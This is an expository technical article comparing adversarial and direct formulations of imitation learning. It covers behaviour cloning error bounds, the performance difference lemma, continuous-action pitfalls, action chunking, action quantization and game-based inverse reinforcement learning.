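# Adversarial and direct formulations of imitation learning, and the trade-offs between them

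## What an imitation learner is asked to do and what it is given

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to perform a task from an expert's demonstrations. Engineers use it when they cannot write down what they want. Reinforcement learning, the standard way to train a program that makes a sequence of decisions, needs a reward, a number at every step that measures how well the task is going. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for good driving, which mixes speed, safety and courtesy in proportions that drivers could not state. But any licensed driver can record an hour of it. The neural network ALVINN learned to steer a vehicle from human driving as early as 1989. *Lecture 7* of Cevher's course on reinforcement learning (2025) lists later applications, from helicopter acrobatics to robots that manipulate objects.

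Adversarial methods treat the missing reward as an opponent's choice and train the learner against that opponent. Direct methods fit a policy or a value function in a single optimization. The two approaches use different resources, and comparing them requires some shared definitions.

### States, actions and returns

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, define the finite-horizon version by a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a distribution over starting states, a transition law $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and a horizon $H$, the number of steps in an episode. For a driver, the state is the position and speed of the car and of nearby cars, and the action is a movement of the wheel and pedals. The transition law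 covers both physics and the behaviour of other drivers. A one-minute episode with ten decisions a second has $H = 600$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything relevant. A photograph of the road is not enough, because it leaves out speed.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it for an episode produces a trajectory, and the policy's return $J(\pi)$ is the expected sum of rewards along that trajectory. The value $V_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected sum of remaining rewards from state $s$ at step $h$ under $\pi$. The Q-function $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and later actions follow $\pi$. Their difference, $A_h^{\pi}(s,a) = Q_h^{\pi}(s,a) - V_h^{\pi}(s)$, is the advantage of $a$, which measures how much the expected reward changes if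 $a$ is taken at step $h$ instead of an action drawn from $\pi$.

The occupancy measure $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ finds itself in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. It turns the return into a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s,a)\,d_h^{\pi}(s,a),$$

which is linear in the reward. Much of the literature works instead with an endless episode in which a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ shrinks later rewards, and there $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the part of $H$. Conventions differ: Agarwal and colleagues multiply the discounted occupancy measure by $1-\gamma$ so that it sums to one, while the course notes *Approximate Planning* leave the factor out. A reader who compares bounds across papers has to check which is in use.

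### The imitation gap under an unknown reward

The learner's aim is to make the imitation gap small. For an expert $\pi_E$ and a learner $\pi$, the gap is

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\bigl(d_h^{\pi_E}(s,a)-d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr)\,r_h(s,a).$$

The learner should perform as well as the expert, and resembling the expert matters only as a means to that. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a simulated drone in a forest. The expert passes each tree sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner that fits the average of those actions stays numerically close to the expert but flies into the trunk.

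Demonstrations supply an estimate of $d^{\pi_E}$, and the learner's own runs supply one of $d^{\pi}$. The reward is missing, and no quantity of demonstrations can pin it down: a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, the expert's included. The common remedy is to choose a class $R$ of candidate rewards and guard against all of them at once:

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{f\in R}\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\bigl(d_h^{\pi_E}(s,a)-d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr)\,f_h(s,a).$$

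Swamy (2026) explains in the doctoral thesis *Efficient Interactive Learning* that if a learner does nearly as well as the expert under the reward in $R$ that separates them most, it must also do nearly as well under the true reward. This holds only if the true reward is in $R$, an instance of the assumption called realizability. If $R$ contains only rewards for speed and lane position, a car can do well under all of them and still follow the next vehicle at two metres.

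A wider class is safer but harder to satisfy. At the extreme, $R$ contains every function with values between 0 and 1, and the right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures, summed over the steps. The learner must then reproduce the expert's whole distribution of states and actions, including aspects irrelevant to the task. With a narrow class, the learner has less to match and the right-hand side can be estimated from fewer demonstrations, but choosing the class requires a stronger guess about what the expert cares about.

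### What the learner may have

Every method starts from demonstrations, normally $n$ trajectories that record the expert's states and actions. Sometimes the actions are missing, as in Cevher's example of a video that shows a car moving but never the driver's hands. A learner with such data cannot copy the expert's actions and must find actions that lead to similar states.

Many methods also need to run the learner's policy in the environment, either simulated or physical. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two levels of access. In the episodic setting, the learner starts each run from the starting distribution and can reach a distant state only through its own actions. With a generative model, it can choose any state and action and sample the next state. The ability to reset to chosen states, such as those in the demonstrations, lies between the two. Such resets are easy in software but often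 difficult on hardware. Swamy gives the example of placing a humanoid robot halfway through a backflip.

The most demanding form of access requires an expert to answer queries during training. In dataset aggregation, or DAgger, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner refits its policy to all the answers so far. AggreVaTe, a related method, requires more from the expert. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, the expert must give the advantage of every available action, which few human drivers, for example, could do.

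### Three costs

These kinds of access give three measures of what a method requires, and a method can require little by one measure and far too much by another. Expert sample complexity is the number of expert trajectories $n$ needed to bring the imitation gap below a target $\varepsilon$. Answers to queries also count here, because they use the expert's time. Interaction complexity is the number of steps or episodes the learner must run. Computation is the work of fitting and searching.

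Agarwal and colleagues' Distribution Matching with Scheffé Tournament assumes that the learner knows the transition law exactly. The learner computes the occupancy measure of every policy in a finite class and picks the policy closest to the demonstrations under a set of test functions, one for each pair of policies. This method uses demonstrations more efficiently than their bound for behaviour cloning (supervised learning of the expert's actions) guarantees, and it takes no steps in the environment. However, it is computationally intractable on any large problem, and Agarwal and colleagues present it only to show what can be learned from the data.

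Swamy and colleagues illustrate how large the learner's search can become with a tree-shaped problem in which every action leads to a new state and the expert always takes the rightmost branch. A learner that has to match total reward over whole trajectories chooses among $|\mathcal{A}|^{H}$ paths, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $H$ is the number of steps. A learner that starts from the expert's state at each level makes $H$ separate choices among $|\mathcal{A}|$ branches. With five actions and ten steps, that is 9,765,625 paths compared with 50 branches. A learner with an exact model can do the larger search by computation, but a learner on a physical robot has no such model and needs more environment steps instead.

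### The performance difference lemma

One identity connects mistakes at single steps to the imitation gap, and most of the theory of imitation learning passes through it. The name and the usual attribution go back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, though Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier analyses already contained it implicitly. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

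$$J(\pi)-J(\pi')=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{(s_h,a_h)\sim\pi}\bigl[A_h^{\pi'}(s_h,a_h)\bigr].$$

The proof takes two lines. Set $V_{H+1}^{\pi'}=0$; then along any trajectory the differences $V_{h+1}^{\pi'}(s_{h+1})-V_h^{\pi'}(s_h)$ add up to $-V_1^{\pi'}(s_1)$, whose expectation is $-J(\pi')$. Adding the rewards that $\pi$ collects gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bigl[r_h+V_{h+1}^{\pi'}(s_{h+1})-V_h^{\pi'}(s_h)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bigl[Q_h^{\pi'}(s_h,a_h)-V_h^{\pi'}(s_h)\bigr].$$

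Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, derives the discounted version by following $\pi$ for one step and $\pi'$ afterwards, recording the difference, and repeating from the next state. Some readers find this alternative derivation more intuitive.

Because the two policies may trade places, the imitation gap has two expansions. Summed over the expert's states, it is

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{(s_h,a_h)\sim\pi_E}\Bigl[Q_h^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)}Q_h^{\pi}(s_h,a)\Bigr],$$

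and summed over the learner's states,

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{(s_h,a_h)\sim\pi}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E(\cdot\mid s_h)}Q_h^{\pi_E}(s_h,a)-Q_h^{\pi_E}(s_h,a_h)\Bigr].$$

The two sums count mistakes differently, as a small example shows. A car earns a reward of 1 for each of ten steps that it spends in its lane. The expert never leaves the lane, and from the shoulder it would steer back in one step. The learner drifts onto the shoulder at the first step with probability 0.1 and then stays there, so its expected return is 9.1 and the gap is 0.9. The sum over expert states contains one mistake, the drift. It reduces the return by 9 under the learner's Q-function, because the learner never gets back to the lane, and $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$. The sum over learner states contains nine mistakes, which are the drift and the eight later steps at which the learner could still have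 earned reward by steering back. Each reduces the return by only 1 under the expert's Q-function, because the expert would recover at once, and $0.1 \times 9$ is also 0.9.

The expansion over expert states needs no environment and no queries, since every state in it comes from the demonstrations. But its weights come from $Q^{\pi}$, which a learner with only recorded data cannot measure because it depends on the unknown reward, the dynamics and the learner's own later behaviour. Swamy and colleagues point out that a function class broad enough to cover every possible $Q^{\pi}$ can be far more complex than a class of rewards. Resets help because a learner that can start from an expert's state can roll out its policy from there and measure its return under a candidate reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this form of the lemma in its analysis,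 but the worst-case gap grows with $H^2$.

The expansion over learner states requires running the learner's policy and having someone supply the expert's action in whatever states it reaches. In return, its weights are the expert's Q-values. The recoverability constant $\kappa$ is the most return the expert could lose through one wrong action before recovering. It equals 1 for the car on the shoulder and can approach $H$ where a single slip sends the car off a cliff. Suppose a learner departs from a deterministic expert with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. If this rate is measured in the expert's states, each departure may lose up to $H$ in return and the gap may reach $\varepsilon H^2$, whereas the gap is at most $\varepsilon\kappa H$ if the same rate holds in the learner's own states.

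The expansion over learner states also shows why demonstrations without actions can suffice when the reward depends only on states. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) derives that the immediate rewards then cancel, leaving the difference between the expected values of the next state under the expert's action and under the learner's. The learner therefore only needs to match the expert's distribution of next states.

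The learner can also work without the lemma, directly from the definition of the gap as a difference of occupancy measures. This definition involves only per-step rewards, so the learner needs neither Q-functions nor expert queries, but it must run its policy to estimate $d^{\pi}$. Traditional inverse reinforcement learning uses this definition.

### What "adversarial" and "direct" mean

An adversarial formulation is a min-max game between two players. The reward player picks the function in $R$ that widens the measured gap between expert and learner, and the policy player changes the policy to narrow it. In the traditional version, each change of reward requires a new reinforcement learning run, called the inner loop. A direct formulation is a single optimization over a policy or a value function, with no separately trained reward player. Researchers use "direct" for three different constructions,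 which remove different parts of the game.

Behaviour cloning never poses the game. It fits the expert's actions by supervised learning, and rewards do not enter the procedure.

A second construction poses the game and then solves the reward player's move by hand. Suppose that every reward in $R$ is a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$ of known features, with weights of length at most 1, and write $\rho(\pi)$ for the expected feature totals under $\pi$. The gap under $w$ is $w\cdot(\rho(\pi_E)-\rho(\pi))$. It is largest when $w$ points along the difference, where it equals the length of that difference. The min-max problem therefore collapses, as Cevher shows, to

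$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \lVert \rho(\pi_E)-\rho(\pi)\rVert_2,$$

where $\Pi$ is the class of policies open to the learner. The opponent is gone, but the search for a policy remains, and so does the need to run it.

The remaining construction is a change of variables. If the policy maximizes reward plus entropy (a bonus for randomness), its action probabilities are proportional to $\exp Q_h(s,a)$, and the value of a state is $V_h(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q_h(s,a)$. The reward is then $r_h(s,a)=Q_h(s,a)-\mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s')]$. Because $Q$ determines both the policy and the reward, a single optimization over $Q$ can replace the adversarial optimization over the two.

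Whether a method is direct or adversarial does not determine whether it is offline or interactive. DAgger is direct, since it is a sequence of supervised fits, yet it needs the environment and the expert throughout. AdVIL, an algorithm by Swamy and colleagues, is adversarial but uses only recorded demonstrations. It takes the expansion over expert states and lets an opponent choose the unknown Q-function. The table extends one from Cevher's lecture that sorts methods by the access they require.

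| Method | Formulation | Expert's actions in the data | Runs its policy in the environment | Queries the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Direct: no game | Required | No | No |
| DAgger | Direct: no game | Required, through queries | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse reinforcement learning with an inner loop | Adversarial | Only if the reward depends on them | Yes | No |
| Imitation with a trained discriminator (a classifier that tells expert from learner) | Adversarial | Only if the classifier uses them | Yes | No |
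| AdVIL | Adversarial | Required | No | No |
| Closed-form reward | Direct: reward player solved by hand | Only if the features use them | Yes | No |
| Single value function | Direct: change of variables | Usually | Usually | No |

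## Fitting the expert's actions by supervised learning

Behaviour cloning takes the fewest resources to run of the direct formulations, because it trains on recorded data alone. However, it may need more demonstrations. For over a decade, the standard analysis had the number required growing with the square of the horizon $H$. Results since 2024 have reduced this to linear growth for many problems with discrete actions. They have also shown that errors can grow exponentially with $H$ when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor torques.

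The engineer splits the demonstrations into state-action pairs, picks a policy class $\Pi$, for instance every setting of the weights of one neural network, and searches it for the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log \pi_h(a_h^j\mid s_h^j).$$

The negative of this sum is the log-loss. With discrete actions, it is the usual classification loss, which language models also minimize when learning to predict the next word. With continuous actions and a Gaussian policy of fixed variance, it reduces to the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions. The engineer holds out some whole trajectories for validation, stops training when the loss on them stops falling, and deploys the policy.

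### How small errors grow

Validation measures the policy in the expert's states, but a deployed policy acts in states that its own earlier actions produced. For a deterministic expert and a per-step error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the expert's states, the performance difference lemma already put the imitation gap at up to $\varepsilon H^2$. A mistake at step $h$ can forfeit only the $H-h+1$ rewards from that step on, which tightens the bound to

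$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-h+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is only an average over the steps, all the mistakes could fall on the first step, and the bound becomes $\varepsilon H^2$. Ross and Bagnell published this quadratic bound in 2010. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) report in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that Ross and Bagnell also gave a three-state problem in which the loss reaches that order.

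A cliff path shows the bound at work. A walker earns 1 for every step on the path, and a single wrong action sends the walker over the edge, where that step and all later ones pay nothing. A learner that errs independently with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step is still on the path after step $h$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^h$, so its expected loss is

$$H-\sum_{h=1}^{H}(1-\varepsilon)^h .$$

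With $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the loss is about 4.9, close to $\varepsilon H^2/2=5$. A policy that is right 99.9 per cent of the time therefore loses almost five per cent of the return. On a path of 200 steps the loss is 18.8, nearly four times as much. If the walker could always climb back by the next step, the loss over 100 steps would be only 0.1. But the demonstrations contain no climbing, so training does not determine what a cloned policy does at the bottom of a cliff.

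The number of demonstrations needed depends on how fast $\varepsilon$ falls with $n$. For a finite policy class $\Pi$, the standard argument bounds $\varepsilon$ by about $\log|\Pi|/n$, where $\log|\Pi|$ measures how many policies the data must rule out. Longer trajectories do not improve this bound because the steps within a trajectory depend on one another. A hundred frames of the same bend, for example, may hold little more information than one. Combining the two bounds gives an imitation gap of order $H^2\log|\Pi|/n$. The bound for DAgger, in which the expert labels the states the learner visits, is $\kappa H\log|\Pi|/n$. This difference was the main theoretical argument for interactive methods.

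### Counting mistakes by the trajectory

Each of the two bounds is tight in some problem, but Foster and colleagues showed that their product can overstate the loss. Let $p(\pi)$ be the probability that a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert at least once during an episode. The learner and the expert visit the same states until they first disagree, so $p(\pi)$ is the same whichever of them is acting. An episode with a disagreement loses at most $H$, so the imitation gap is at most $H\,p(\pi)$.

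A deterministic policy $\pi$ with disagreement probability $p(\pi)$ matches all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p(\pi))^n\le e^{-np(\pi)}$. By a union bound over $\Pi$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that fits the data perfectly has $p(\pi)\le\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The gap is then at most $H\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. This bound is a factor of $H$ smaller than the previous one and requires no queries.

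The cliff calculation still holds because it kept $\varepsilon$ fixed. The walker with $\varepsilon=0.001$ falls in 9.5 per cent of episodes. A deterministic policy that disagreed with the expert in that share of episodes would match 100 demonstrations with a probability of about 0.00005. If slips are spread evenly along the path, longer demonstrations reveal them more often, and the $\varepsilon$ that remains after training shrinks in proportion to $1/H$. If they are concentrated in a few episodes, $\varepsilon$ can stay near $\log|\Pi|/n$, but the share of episodes with any slip then stays near that value too.

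This short argument requires a perfect fit and a deterministic expert. The log-loss allows a more general one. A trajectory's probability is a product of policy terms and transition terms, and the transition terms are the same for every policy. Minimizing the log-loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation of the distribution of whole trajectories. Write $P_E$ and $P_\pi$ for the distributions that the expert and a policy $\pi$ produce. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

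$$D^2(P_E,P_\pi)=\sum_{\tau}\Bigl(\sqrt{P_E(\tau)}-\sqrt{P_\pi(\tau)}\Bigr)^2=2-2\sum_\tau\sqrt{P_E(\tau)P_\pi(\tau)},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions without overlap. On one expert trajectory, the expected value of $\sqrt{P_\pi(\tau)/P_E(\tau)}$ is $1-D^2/2$. Over $n$ independent trajectories, the product of these ratios has expectation $(1-D^2/2)^n\le e^{-nD^2/2}$. Maximum likelihood prefers $\pi$ to the expert's own policy only if that product is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. Summing over the class gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

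$$D^2(P_E,P_{\hat\pi})\ \le\ \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon does not appear. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues then prove that the imitation gap is at most $4G\,D^2$, where $G$ is the largest total reward an episode can pay. The constant is loose. For the cliff walker, $D^2$ is about 0.098 and the bound is 39, while the true loss is 4.9.

The result assumes realizability and a bound $G$ on total reward. The proof uses realizability when it compares $\hat\pi$ with the expert's policy as a member of $\Pi$, and the guarantee weakens if $\Pi$ does not contain that policy. If each step can give a reward of 1, then $G=H$ and the rate is $H\log|\Pi|/n$. When the only reward is a 1 for success at the end of the episode, $G=1$ and $H$ does not appear in the bound.

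Training must also come close to the minimum. Foster and colleagues show that falling short of the minimum log-loss by $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ per trajectory adds a performance loss of order $G\,\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. Training logs, however, usually contain averages per step. A fixed shortfall per step is $H$ times as large over a trajectory, so the quadratic growth in $H$ returns when there are rewards at every step.

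### Experts whose actions vary

A stochastic expert takes more demonstrations to copy than a deterministic one. Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin at the first step to choose between two roads, one of which gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other nothing. From $n$ demonstrations, the learner estimates the probability of taking the rewarded road with a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. Over $H$ steps, its expected return differs from the expert's by $H$ times the error in that estimate. With $H=100$ and $n=100$, the typical difference is 5, and the learner's expected return is as likely to be higher than the expert's as lower.

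Foster and colleagues' general bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_E^2\log|\Pi|}{n}}+\frac{G\log|\Pi|}{n},\qquad \sigma_E^2=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\bigl[A_h^{\pi_E}(s_h,a_h)^2\bigr].$$

The quantity $\sigma_E^2$ never exceeds the variance of the expert's return. It is zero for a deterministic expert, which restores the faster rate. It can also be of order $H^2$, as in the coin toss, which gives the worst case of $H\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$. If no single action changes the expected return by more than a constant, $\sigma_E^2$ is at most of order $H$, and the number of demonstrations needed grows linearly with the horizon. Foster and colleagues prove a matching lower bound that applies to learners that query the expert.

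### What shared parameters do to the rate

$\log|\Pi|$ can also contain a factor of $H$. If the policy is a single lookup table, with one action per state used at every step, there are $|\mathcal A|^{|\mathcal S|}$ possible policies, so $\log|\Pi|=|\mathcal S|\log|\mathcal A|$. With a separate table for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ is $H$ times larger, and the deterministic rate becomes $H^2|\mathcal S|\log|\mathcal A|/n$. Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 that no offline method can improve on the order $H^2/n$ in tabular problems. This is consistent with the linear rate for shared parameters, because their lower bound applies to policies with a separate table for each step.

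| Expert | Policy class | Bound on the imitation gap | Trajectories for a gap of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Parameters shared across steps | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon$ |
| Deterministic | A separate table for each step | $H^2\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\log\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/n$ | $H^2\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\log\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/\varepsilon$ |
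| Stochastic | Parameters shared across steps | $H\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n}$ | $H^2\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |

The entries omit constants and assume rewards of up to 1 per step. Many papers instead cap the total reward of an episode at 1, which changes the powers of $H$. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) converts the earlier results to that scale, where the tabular requirement of $|\mathcal S|H^2/\varepsilon$ trajectories becomes $|\mathcal S|H/\varepsilon$.

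Querying the expert still helps when the policy has a separate table for each step, because a log-loss version of DAgger replaces one factor of $H$ with $\kappa$. When steps share parameters, queries bring no general improvement. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner has a gap of at least order $H/n$, even with queries, known dynamics and $\kappa=1$. Since nearly all practical systems use one network for every step, this result weakens the horizon-based argument for interaction. Interaction can help for other reasons. In another of their examples, the expert's first action is very hard to model but the second step can repair any error, so DAgger needs only a handful of episodes while offline methods need many.

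Their experiments are consistent with the role of $\log|\Pi|$. They normalized rewards so that the expert's average total was 1, and gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert. On a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap between learner and expert stayed roughly flat or shrank as the horizon $H$ rose from 50 to 500 steps. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the gap grew with $H$. Longer bracket sequences require a more complex expert, and the norms of the expert network's weights, a proxy for complexity, also grew.

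### Continuous actions

The statistical theory of behaviour cloning has a large gap when actions are continuous and the expert is deterministic, although *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) calls the statistical picture "fairly complete". The arguments so far treat any action that differs from the expert's as an error, even if the learner steers at 0.3126 when the expert steered at 0.3127.

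*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) makes this point using functions on the unit interval whose slope is at most 1. From $n$ noiseless samples, a learner can come within about $1/n$ of such a function, yet its chance of matching the exact value at a new point is zero. Using the Hellinger distance doesn't help, because the distributions of the expert's and the learner's trajectories then don't overlap. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the flat curve observed for the simulated walker, whose actions are continuous and whose expert was deterministic.

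The natural substitute is the distance between the two actions, and then the dynamics decide whether a small distance stays small. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems that look safe. The effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially with time, both in open loop, when the system runs on actions fixed in advance, and in closed loop, when the expert reacts to the state. They consider learners whose policies are smooth and either deterministic or noisy in a way that does not depend on the state. For every algorithm that returns such policies, some system of this kind makes the execution error at least of order

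$$\min\bigl\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\ c\bigr\},$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is the error that supervised learning can reach on the expert's states and the ceiling $c$ depends on how smooth the policy is. At $H=100$ the multiplier is about 131. The bound restricts the policy and not the way of finding it, so it applies equally to offline reinforcement learning, and to inverse reinforcement learning without access to the environment.

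The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The state has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and near the origin the expert's trajectories all have $x_1=0$. They therefore determine the learner's response to $x_2$ but not its response to $x_1$, which for a smooth policy is approximately $a\,x_1$ for some number $a$. At every step $x_1$ is then multiplied by $1+\mu+a$ in one system and by $a-(1-\mu/4)$ in the other, where $\mu$ is a constant between 0 and 1/2. It shrinks in the first system only if $-2-\mu<a<-\mu$, and in the second only if $-\mu/4<a<2-\mu/4$. These intervals do not overlap, so any choice of $a$ makes $x_1$ grow exponentially in at least one system. Taking no action would be safe in both, but it would not reproduce the expert's response to $x_2$.

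The initial error comes from another region, where half the episodes start. The expert's action there follows a curved function that the learner cannot recover exactly from a finite sample. The expert reaches the origin in one step, but the learner misses it slightly, so $x_1$ is not zero.

Each restriction on the learner matters. In a one-dimensional version, the next state is either $cx+u$ or $-cx+u$ for a known $c>1$, and the learner does not know which. A policy that depends on the time step can alternate between $u=-cx$ and $u=cx$, which brings the state to zero within two steps in either case. But if the system may be unstable in open loop, Simchowitz and colleagues prove error growth of order $2^H\varepsilon_n$, up to a constant ceiling, for every offline algorithm and every kind of policy, provided the state has enough dimensions. Only different data can help in that case, and they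 show that plain behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out.

### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Roboticists already used two practices that fit these exceptions, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses and tests both. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and executes them without looking at the state in between. If the system is open-loop stable, errors decay during each chunk, before the policy can react to them and amplify them. The total squared deviation from the expert's trajectory is then at most a constant times the error on expert data, whatever the horizon, and the necessary chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants.

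On a simulated task of hanging a tool, executing longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions the network predicted mattered much less. The robot's low-level controller drives the arm to each commanded position, so the system the policy controls is stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such controller, and chunking ruined its performance.

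For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations but record the action the expert intended, so the data show how the expert corrects small disturbances. They leave half the trajectories free of noise, because a learner trained only on disturbed ones would be slightly off along the normal path. The resulting bound on the deviation grows linearly with $H$. In simulation, the method matched DAgger on HalfCheetah, although it collected its data in one round and never ran the learner's policy during collection. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones failed badly at large noise levels. The method requires an expert who can keep working while noise disturbs the controls, and Zhang and colleagues caution that such noise may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

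### Rounding actions to a finite set

A different response is to make the actions discrete. Robot policies built on transformers, the architecture of language models, commonly divide each action dimension into bins and predict a bin. The log-loss analysis then applies again, but the executed action differs from the expert's by a rounding error $\varepsilon_q$ that no amount of data removes. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, bound the combined effect for a stochastic expert by

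$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}+H^2\varepsilon_q,$$

up to constants. They assume that disturbances under the expert's policy die away exponentially and that the policies' action probabilities change gradually with the state. Their lower bound has $H\varepsilon_q$ in place of $H^2\varepsilon_q$, and the difference is large in practice. With 256 equal bins on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, $\varepsilon_q$ is about 0.004, so at $H=100$ the two terms are about 39 and 0.4, out of a possible return of 100.

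The choice of bins matters as much as their number. Equal bins guarantee a small rounding error for every action. A learned codebook, which an encoder fits to the expert's actions, guarantees a small error only on average over the expert's data, and may assign neighbouring actions to distant codes. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth deterministic expert in which the average rounding error on expert data is of order $\varepsilon_q$, yet the rounded policy loses a constant fraction of the return. The example assumes unlimited data, so the loss comes entirely from the codebook.

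Their remedy is for the learner to also fit a model of the transitions, run its policy inside that model from the true starting state, and execute the resulting list of actions in the real system. This reduces the rounding term to $H\varepsilon_q$ and does not need the smoothness assumption. The list of actions amounts to a single action chunk that spans the whole episode. The method relies on stability in the same way, and it also requires learning a model that is accurate over $H$ steps.

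### Low validation loss, poor rollouts

In all these failures, the usual training curve shows no sign of a problem. Validation states come from the expert's trajectories, so even a larger validation set contains none of the states that only the learner reaches. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a network with squared error on their two-system construction, the validation loss fell throughout training while the error in rollouts rose. The standard practice of selecting the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have picked a policy from the end of the run, when the rollouts were worst. Even random actions did better than the learned policies on that system, because the system was stable and damped their effects.

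How well validation loss predicts reward depends on the choice of loss. Foster and colleagues compared checkpoints from a single training run on the simulated walker, with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps each. Validation loss tracked reward closely under the log-loss, but under squared error a cluster of checkpoints had nearly the same validation loss and widely different rewards. An estimate of the Hellinger distance between whole trajectories predicted reward well in both cases, but computing it requires sample trajectories, so an engineer who cannot run the policy, even in simulation, has no comparable check before deployment.

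## Running inverse reinforcement learning as a game between a reward and a policy

An engineer who can run the policy can use inverse reinforcement learning, which compares the reward the policy collects with the expert's. The adversarial form takes the worst-case gap over the reward class $R$ as its objective:

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \max_{f\in R}\ U(\pi,f),\qquad U(\pi,f)=J(\pi_E,f)-J(\pi,f),$$

where $J(\pi,f)$ is the return of $\pi$ under the reward $f$. The reward player chooses $f$ and the policy player chooses $\pi$. A policy that keeps the maximum below $\varepsilon$ has a gap below $\varepsilon$ under every reward in $R$, including the true one if it belongs to $R$. When $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, at least one policy achieves this for any $\varepsilon$, because $U(\pi_E,f)=0$ for every $f$.

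The gap $U$ covers full episodes of the learner's own behaviour, so for the cliff walker it includes the time spent at the bottom. When the policy is deployed, errors cannot compound beyond what $U$ already measures.

### Two routes and a learner that keeps switching

Suppose an expert commutes by routes A and B and takes each of them half the time. The features are the share of time on each route, so the expert's average is one half for both. The shares always sum to one, which means that only the difference between their weights matters. Let the reward be $w$ on route A and $-w$ on route B, with $w$ between $-1$ and 1. A learner that takes route A with probability $p$ has an expected return of $w(2p-1)$, the expert's is 0, and the gap is

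$$U=w(1-2p).$$

The players cycle forever if each one gives its best response, the optimal choice against the other player's current one. When the learner takes route A, the reward player sets $w=-1$, which rewards route B. Reinforcement learning then returns a policy that always takes route B, the reward player switches to $w=1$, and the learner goes back to route A. Every policy in the cycle has a worst-case gap of 1, the largest possible here, but the average of the policies takes each route half the time and has a gap of 0 under every $w$.

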